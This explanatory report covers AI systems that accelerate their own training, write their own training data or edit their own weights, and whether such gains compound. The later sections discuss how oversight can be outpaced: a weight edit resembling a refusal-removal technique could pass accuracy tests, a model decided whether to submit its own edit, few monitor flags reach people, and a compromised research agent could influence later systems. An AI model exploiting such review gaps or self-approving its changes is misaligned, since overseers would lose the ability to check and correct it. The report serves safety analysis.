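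## Systems that speed up their own training or edit their own weights

The coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolds leave the language model's weights unchanged, so the model's abilities limit how far the agents can improve. A system can also help produce better weights by making training faster, writing its own training data or changing the weights directly.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a coding agent that uses the company's Gemini language models to search for better algorithms. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a user supplies instructions, a first version of the code and an evaluator. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

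1. It takes some of the better programs from its store as parents.
2. Language models propose changes to them.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The best correct programs go into the store, where they can become parents.

The store also preserves variety. It can use a method called MAP-Elites, which sorts programs by traits such as length and keeps the best of each kind. If the best short program takes 9 ms and the best long one takes 7 ms, a new short program that takes 8 ms replaces the old short one, even though it is slower than the long one. A later change may make the new short program the fastest.

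AlphaEvolve has improved some of the systems that Google uses to train Gemini. Google Cloud reports that a better way of scheduling tasks in its data centres recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. The new scheduler had been in use for over a year by May 2025, according to AIwire (2025). AlphaEvolve also sped up an important kernel, a program that performs one operation on a chip, in this case multiplying large matrices. It found a better way to split the matrices into smaller pieces, which by Google's own figures made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

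Scheduling and kernel speed suit AlphaEvolve because a computer can measure both. Other problems take more preparation. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that these experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. Much of the domain knowledge in such a search is in the evaluator, which people write and AlphaEvolve cannot change.

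### Why a 23% faster kernel saves 1%

If a kernel takes up a share p of the training time and becomes s times as fast, training takes

(1 − p) + p/s

of its former time. A kernel that is 1.23 times as fast takes 18.7% less time. Since this saved 1% of the total, the kernel must have taken up about 5.3% of training time (0.01/0.187). Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. This limit is known as Amdahl's law.

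Making the same kernel another 23% faster would save less time, only 0.8%, because its share of the total has fallen to about 4.4%.

Speeding up a kernel helps more when the kernel takes up a larger share of training time. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) describes a hand-designed kernel for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each part of a text to the others. The kernel was about twice as fast as its predecessor, but it made whole training runs at most 1.3 times as fast. By the same formula, attention had taken up roughly 46% of the time in the runs that sped up most. In the protein-folding model AlphaFold, attention took up 34% of training time and layer normalisation, a smaller operation, took up 14%, according to *ScaleFold* (2024). Removing all the time spent on attention would make AlphaFold's training about 1.5 times as fast.

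Large gains therefore require improvements to many components. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes an agent that works through a program's kernels one at a time. After each edit, a benchmark runs five stages of correctness checks, and a controlling program keeps the edit, reverts it or moves on to another kernel. A final test measures the speed of the whole program to check whether the separate gains add up.

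Agents can now write kernels that compete with expert-written ones. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) reports that an agent started from a slow attention kernel and produced one that beat cuDNN, Nvidia's library, in 111 of 145 scenarios on Hopper chips. This kernel handles only the forward pass, in which a model computes its output. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights.

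Anthropic gives its models a related task, making code that trains an AI model run faster. The company reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. This is a large improvement in the models' ability to optimise code, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic could train its next model 52 times as fast. A 52-fold speed-up leaves only 1.9% of the original running time, so any parts of the program that couldn't be sped up must have taken no more than that. The test program must therefore have had a lot of waste in nearly every part, whereas engineers have already spent years removing waste from the code that trains large commercial models.

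### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

Faster training produces the same weights sooner. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, instead had a model choose what to train on. Their system, SEAL, works like a student who writes notes from a textbook and studies the notes. In the main experiment, it learned facts from short passages:

1. The model reads a passage and writes five sets of notes, each listing statements that follow from it.
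2. For each set, the system trains a copy of the model on the notes.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The system trains the original model to write notes more like those of the best copy.

The first three steps store knowledge, and the fourth improves the procedure for storing it. Zweiger and colleagues used a version of Alibaba's Qwen with seven billion weights. After two rounds with 50 passages each, they tested the model on new passages. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

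| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the original model's notes | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

SEAL's notes were slightly more useful than those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But part of the gain came from having notes at all. With one passage at a time, the original model's notes added 6.2 points, and learning to write better ones added another 7.3. With 200 passages together, learning to write better notes added only 2.8 points. Further rounds of training brought diminishing returns.

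In a second experiment, a small Llama model chose how to train itself on grid puzzles, including whether to add rotated copies of the examples and how large each training adjustment should be. Its choices led to a correct answer in 72.5% of 40 attempts, compared with 20% before it had learned to choose. The evidence is limited because there were only eight test puzzles, all selected because the model could solve them with a good training setup, and it solved all eight with a setup designed by people.

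SEAL also forgot some of what it had learned as Zweiger and colleagues updated it on one passage after another. Its accuracy on earlier passages fell gradually but didn't collapse. OOPS avoids this by freezing each solution, but a neural network stores many facts in the same weights, so learning a new one can damage the others. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalizing updates that lower performance on earlier tasks. This would protect only the tasks that the system retests, and retesting would take longer as the number of tasks grew.

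The tests already take a lot of computation. Evaluating one set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires training and testing a copy of the model. Two rounds with 50 passages and five sets of notes per passage would take about four to six hours if the evaluations ran one after another.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a model could in principle write any code to modify itself, but that study and SEAL both let the model choose only the data and training settings for a fixed update procedure. SEAL also needs passages that come with questions and answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions, but it might then earn a high reward by asking easy ones.

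### A model that edits its own weights

SEAL leaves the calculation of new weights to an ordinary training algorithm. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had a model write the changes itself. They used a version of Qwen with 27 billion weights, which often used up its allowance of tokens before finishing its answers to math problems. Their main protocol has five steps:

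1. The model receives its graded answers to 256 practice problems.
2. It writes Python code that reads and changes its weights. The software blocks any attempt to run a training algorithm.
3. It can run itself up to 20 times, either to compare the edited and original versions on the same problems or to examine its internal activity.
4. The researchers' software tests the edit on 256 reserved problems.
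5. The model sees the result and either submits or withdraws the edit.

Fan and colleagues then tested each submitted edit on 490 new problems, with eight answers per problem. The original model got 57.2% of the answers right. The table shows all eight sessions, with changes in percentage points.

| Session | Edit | Change on reserved problems | Decision | Change on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
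| 1 | Large change to a memory setting in 7 layers | +2.5 | submitted | +0.5 |
| 2 | Change along one direction in the last layer | +6.6 | submitted | +4.0 |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | – | withdrawn | – |
| 5 | Change to memory decay in one layer | +0.2 | withdrawn | – |
| 6 | Change to memory decay in 9 layers | +0.2 | withdrawn | – |
| 8 | Small change to a memory setting in 48 layers | +2.5 | submitted | +6.6 |

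The best edit raised accuracy to 63.8% by adding 0.5 to a setting in every layer of a certain type. According to the model's explanation, this change makes those layers forget earlier text faster and so get stuck less often. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, so the improvement may have come mainly from finishing more answers rather than from better reasoning. Users would still benefit, because the edited model needs no extra computation per answer.

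Two of the three submitted edits produced statistically significant gains. Fan and colleagues chose the problems and the statistical test in advance and reported all eight sessions, so the larger gains are unlikely to be due to luck. But the check before submission predicted the size of the gains poorly. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points on the reserved problems, but 0.5 and 6.6 points respectively on the new ones. One possible reason is that the check allowed 4,096 tokens per answer and the final evaluation allowed 16,384.

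Fan and colleagues also write that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions. This depends on the order of the sessions, because each one started from the original weights and a submitted edit replaced the previous one without being compared with it. If session 8 had come before session 2, accuracy would have fallen from 63.8% to 61.3%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an edited model can improve itself again.

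Under an earlier protocol without the check on reserved problems, one edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3%, and the model withdrew a second edit. Two more sessions used an early version of the main protocol and produced no submission.

Smaller versions of Qwen did worse. The version with two billion weights made no edit, and those with four and nine billion added random noise to their weights. The four-billion version withdrew its edits after it could no longer solve any of its test problems. The nine-billion version submitted its edit, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges as models get larger, but they report only one completed self-editing session for each smaller version. Even the largest version submitted nothing in five of its eight main sessions, so a single failure is weak evidence that a smaller version can never succeed.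 The way they failed is more informative, because the four- and nine-billion versions kept guessing after their own tests had shown that the noise was harmful.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced eight rows of one weight matrix with strong noise, which reduced accuracy to zero. Weaker noise in the same rows had hardly affected accuracy. The undamaged model examined the damaged copy, found a weight 1,397 times the typical size for that matrix, and limited the extreme values. This raised accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The model also changed 19 healthy matrices. If it had changed only the damaged one, accuracy would have risen to 55.0%. The diagnosis was impressive, but noise this strong is unusually easy to find.

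Two weeks earlier, on 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT had published a blog post about a strong model editing a weaker one. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by the newspaper's automated newsroom, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a math test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The small model had tended to repeat itself endlessly. Astra could not improve another small model that rarely did this, which suggests that the method works best when a model can already solve a problem but one identifiable fault gets in the way.

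The Rio Times had found no independent replication of Fan and colleagues' results by 26 November, ten days after the preprint appeared. The lack of replication so soon doesn't count against the results, but so far they come from one team and one family of models, and the self-improvement results cover only math problems.

### Changing the model and the scaffold together

A scaffold that suits one model may not suit its successor. In *HELIX*, Fan and Huang (2026) therefore propose alternating between building scaffolds and training the model. Developers build and test many scaffolds for the current model, train the model on records of those tests, and then rebuild the scaffolds for the new model.

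Even a poor scaffold can produce useful training data. If two scaffolds fix the same fault but one also breaks something else, the pair gives the model an example of a better and a worse solution. Both solutions would pass a test that checked only for the original fault.

Fan and Huang tested 65 scaffolds with the same model. The best solved 4.0% more tasks than Pi, an existing scaffold. All 65 together solved up to 58.0% more than Pi, counting a task as solved if any of them succeeded, but to get that result a user would have to know in advance which scaffold to use for each task. Further tests yielded 438 training records. These records are the evidence for the second half of the proposed cycle, but Fan and Huang did not show that a model improved after training on them, so the full cycle has yet to be demonstrated.

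### What tests of new weights miss

Reviewers can read a change to code, although its length may make this hard in practice. One kernel in *Ask, Don't Equip* has about 10,200 lines. But a new kernel has a narrow job, so a test can compare its output with the old kernel's. New weights, by contrast, are supposed to make a model behave differently, and no complete list of acceptable differences exists.

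Fan and colleagues argue that people can read, compare and undo their model's edits "like a commit" (a recorded change in a software project). This is true of the instructions that make the edit, but not of its effects. The best edit takes one line to describe. It corrected 439 answers but made 182 previously correct ones wrong, and nobody could have identified those 182 by reading the line. SEAL's notes pose the same problem, because a reviewer can check every statement in them without learning which older facts the model will forget.

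A useful edit can also resemble a dangerous one. Several of the model's edits weakened its activity along a single direction, or pattern of internal activity. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues used the same kind of edit to stop language models from refusing harmful requests. If an edit intended to reduce repetition also weakened refusals, a math test would not reveal it, and neither would SEAL's tests, which cover only the passages.

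More tests would help, but they can't cover everything. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives an example with three-bit inputs. One rule outputs 1 if the first two bits differ, and another copies the third bit. Both rules output 0 for 110 and 1 for 101 and 011, so these three tests can't tell them apart. For 100, the first rule outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. A tester who knows both rules can easily choose an input that separates them, but nobody has a list of all the rules that a network with 27 billion weights might have learned.

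A low average error rate also doesn't show that a learner handles rare cases well. In Lu's simulations, a learner could stop consulting its teacher once a statistical test indicated an error rate of at most 2%. When 99% of inputs came from a limited set of common cases, the learner passed this test in about 91% of trials. Under a stricter rule that required certainty about every possible input, it could stop in only about 5% of trials, because it had seen too few rare cases. A 2% error rate is acceptable for many uses, but not if the errors are concentrated in requests for help with a weapon.

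Fan and colleagues propose that people evaluate every self-made model for safety as well as performance, and that a person approve it before use. Their experiments don't test this proposal. They measured accuracy and whether the model finished its answers. The model decided whether to submit an edit after seeing its test result, and the researchers' software enforced no minimum score. A rule for accepting edits that is set outside the model would be safer, because acceptance should not depend on the judgement of the system being checked.

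Requiring human approval would at least stop a model from putting its own edit into use, but the reviewer would have little evidence beyond the same test results and might have to decide very quickly. A session takes about three hours on one graphics processor, so 100 processors could run 800 sessions a day. If three in eight led to a submission, as in the experiment, a reviewer would receive 300 new models a day and have about a minute and a half for each in an eight-hour shift. Keeping the old weights would allow a bad approval to be undone, but only after someone had noticed the harm.

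## Whether the gains compound

A better system finds its next improvement sooner only if that improvement isn't too much harder to find. Whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down therefore depends on how fast the system's ability grows compared with how fast the remaining improvements get harder.

### A simple growth model

If each improvement multiplies the system's search speed by s, but takes c times as much searching to find as the last one, then each improvement takes c/s times as long to find as the one before.

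If s is 1.5 and c is 1.2, each round takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 days, the next three take 80, 64 and 51. The total cannot exceed 100/(1 − 0.8), or 500 days. Ten rounds take 446 days and make the system 58 times as fast. In this model, an unlimited number of further rounds would fit into the remaining 54 days. That is physically impossible, so the model must stop applying before then.

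If s is 1.2 and c is 1.5, each round takes 1.25 times as long as the one before. Ten rounds take about nine years and make the system only six times as fast. Its speed keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If s and c are equal, every round takes the same time and speed grows exponentially.

In practice, s and c won't stay constant. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. Once the easy improvements, the low-hanging apples, are gone, c may rise sharply.

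The model also assumes that a faster system speeds up every part of a round. If each round includes ten days of testing that nothing can shorten, 100 rounds take at least 1,000 days, and the 500-day limit no longer holds. The model leaves out new chips and outside data, which could shorten a round, and harmful changes that pass the acceptance test, which could make s less than 1.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

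Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this question on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky argued that people have improved their tools and knowledge while their brains stayed much the same, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve the intelligence that produced them. He expected this loop either to die out or to accelerate sharply. Steady growth would require difficulty to rise at almost exactly the same rate as ability, which is the case where c equals s.

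In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky described the issue as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment. He thought human evolution suggested that the returns are high, because natural selection had produced much larger and more capable brains without each step taking longer and longer. This is some evidence that c is low, but only weak evidence about s, because evolution didn't use the brains it produced to design the next ones.

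Hanson replied that technology advances mostly through many small contributions, which people and firms share, copy and trade. A single project that relied on its own improvements would have to out-innovate the rest of the world. He also thought that a mind's abilities depend more on a large store of knowledge than on a few insights into its design. He expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow much faster, but with the growth widely spread.

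The NanoGPT speedrun, in which participants try to train a small language model as quickly as possible, fits his account of how improvements add up. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 steps made training 33 times as fast, an average gain of 4.4% per step. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. AI agents had made only small contributions.

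However, small contributions don't have to come from many organisations. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A company with that many agents might make thousands of small improvements and keep them private. The disagreement is then about how much a leading project still needs from outsiders, such as ideas, data and chips.

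### The objection from complexity theory

Sceptics use complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to argue that self-improvement will soon become very slow. For many design problems, such as finding the smallest circuit that performs a given task, the worst-case running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If each extra component doubles the search, a system 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more components.

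The usual answer is that these results concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, while a self-improving system only has to improve on its current methods. For example, no known fast method always finds the shortest route through a set of cities, but heuristics routinely find routes within a few per cent of the shortest, even for thousands of cities.

Worst-case theorems don't rule out rapid improvement, but having good approximations is not enough to guarantee it. For example, once a route is within 2% of the shortest possible, further search can shorten it by at most 2%.

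### A toy simulation

A simulation by niplav, in *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, combines two ways of searching for a better program. Each point on a grid represents a program and has a score for intelligence. At every step, the system does the following:

1. It takes one step of hill climbing, looking only at the adjacent points.
2. It checks every point in a surrounding block and moves to the highest (brute-force search). The block gets larger as the system's intelligence rises.
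3. Its resources grow by 0.1%, which adds up to nearly an eightfold increase over the 2,048 steps of a run.

Hill climbing stops at the first peak, even if a higher one lies nearby. Brute-force search can reach the higher peak once the block is large enough to include it. The system may therefore make little progress for a long time and then jump, which can't happen in a model with constant s and c. Nine of the 14 runs had at least one jump after the first step, and one jump made the system about 16 times as intelligent.

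The simulation doesn't show which method is better, because the block usually includes all the points that hill climbing would check. It also counts a search of ten points and a search of a million as one step each, so it leaves out most of the computation used in searching. The scores come from a method for drawing artificial landscapes, in which neighbouring points tend to have similar heights, whereas most real programs would be useless and a few would be very good. niplav acknowledged these problems and later wrote that they no longer endorsed the post much. The simulation illustrates how jumps could happen but gives little evidence that they will.

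### Gains from within and from outside

Lu's 2026 theory is about which tasks a self-improving agent could solve given unlimited time. Let A be a source of information that the agent can consult, such as a database. A task is solvable with A if some program that can consult A gives the right answer to every input in finite time.

Lu proves that an agent that rewrites itself can solve only tasks that were already solvable with A, even if it rewrites its evaluator and its improver any number of times. One fixed program can simulate the agent's whole history, including every rewrite, so that program can solve anything the agent solves. So no series of rewrites can produce a general test of whether programs that consult A will ever stop.

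The environment can raise the limit. If the agent can also consult an outside source E, such as a teacher or an experiment, the limit becomes whatever is solvable with A and E together. This is higher only if no program with access to A could have worked out E's answers. In that case, the agent can solve new tasks by passing questions to E, without any change to its code. A fixed file of training data doesn't raise the limit, because a program could have contained the file from the start.

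Some information has to come from outside the agent. Suppose a person secretly chooses one of two goals for an agent, and everything the agent can observe is the same in both cases. The agent can't work out which goal was chosen by reasoning, however long it tries, but it can learn this from one truthful message from the person.

These limits still allow very large practical gains. An agent could keep responding faster by storing the answers to more questions, without ever solving a task that was previously unsolvable. AlphaZero's training likewise saved a great deal of search, but an exhaustive search could in principle have found the same moves. Lu's theory therefore sets no limit on the speed of self-improvement, and it doesn't determine whether c/s is above or below 1.

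### Estimates from AI companies

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compared a fuller growth model with data from AI companies. They asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed constant, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, this requires

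return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1.

Each factor measures how strongly one quantity responds to another in proportional terms. Cunningham and colleagues set the first at 1 because the efficiency of training algorithms and the research effort behind it have both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The last factor is about 6.5 on this scale, so the middle one has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

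Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies at that time hadn't established that AI made engineers faster, while Anthropic's engineers more recently reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points, which raises research effort by a factor of roughly 1.5, but the next doubling takes twice as much effort. In the simple model, s is therefore about 1.5 and c is 2, so each doubling takes about a third longer than the last, provided that doubling the effort doubles the pace.

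The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineering is only part of research. But the estimate is an average, so recent gains could be larger. If the first eight points had raised productivity by only 20% and the last eight had produced the rest of the fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have added about 16%, which is roughly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is getting stronger and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

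They also describe temporary "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the training process until Amdahl's law or a natural ceiling limits further gains. For instance, a kernel already running at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed. Their calculation leaves out one source of acceleration, the revenue from better AI systems that pays for more chips.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates AI involvement from 0 (none) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. None of the work had reached level 5.

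Yet research at the company hasn't sped up nearly as much as one might expect from these figures. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The two findings are compatible because even if 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with much of the other work, but experiments still take time to run.

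OpenAI has published a measure of how much its researchers use AI. A chart that Willison (2026) describes shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. We can't tell from spending alone how much faster the research went.

Better data would now do more than better modelling to settle whether the gains compound. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR warns that staff surveys about AI's effect on their work are hard to calibrate. It also criticises Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report for overlooking the possibility that research accelerates substantially before AI can do all of it. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026), Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at the research organisation RAND found no systematic reporting on how much research AI companies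 have automated, how much computing power goes to experiments directed by AI, or how many improvements come from AI's ideas. Some of this data would be easy to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### Why speed matters for safety

The faster improvements arrive, the less time people have to check each one before the next. Suppose a thorough safety review takes 20 days, reviewers handle one change at a time, and the first round of improvement takes 100 days. With s at 1.5 and c at 1.2, reviewers keep up for the first eight rounds, which take 416 days in total, but the ninth round takes only 17 days. In the model, all improvements after the eighth arrive within the next 84 days, and reviewers have time to check only four of them.

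Reviewers can fall behind even if improvement is slowing down. With s at 1.2, c at 1.5 and a first round of five days, the system completes seven rounds in 75 days, while reviewers finish checking three. For safety, how long a round takes relative to a review matters more than whether progress is accelerating.

A company could make every change wait for review, so that no round took less than 20 days. This would work, but the company would have a strong reason to shorten the review, especially if a competitor did no review. This pressure already exists on a smaller scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code.

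Automated checks are faster, and Anthropic relies on them heavily. In August 2026, an automated monitor examined more than a billion decisions by the company's agents and blocked about one in 47,000, Mint reports. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people receive about 50 of them, so a problem that the automated systems consistently misjudge may never reach a person. Monitoring what agents do is also different from establishing that a new model is safe to use.

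Cunningham and colleagues warn that sudden gains in capability would leave less time to put technical and social safeguards in place. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI research agents have insider access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so a compromised agent could subtly influence later systems. If reviewers took 20 days to find the compromise and a new version came out every five days, four more versions might already have inherited it.
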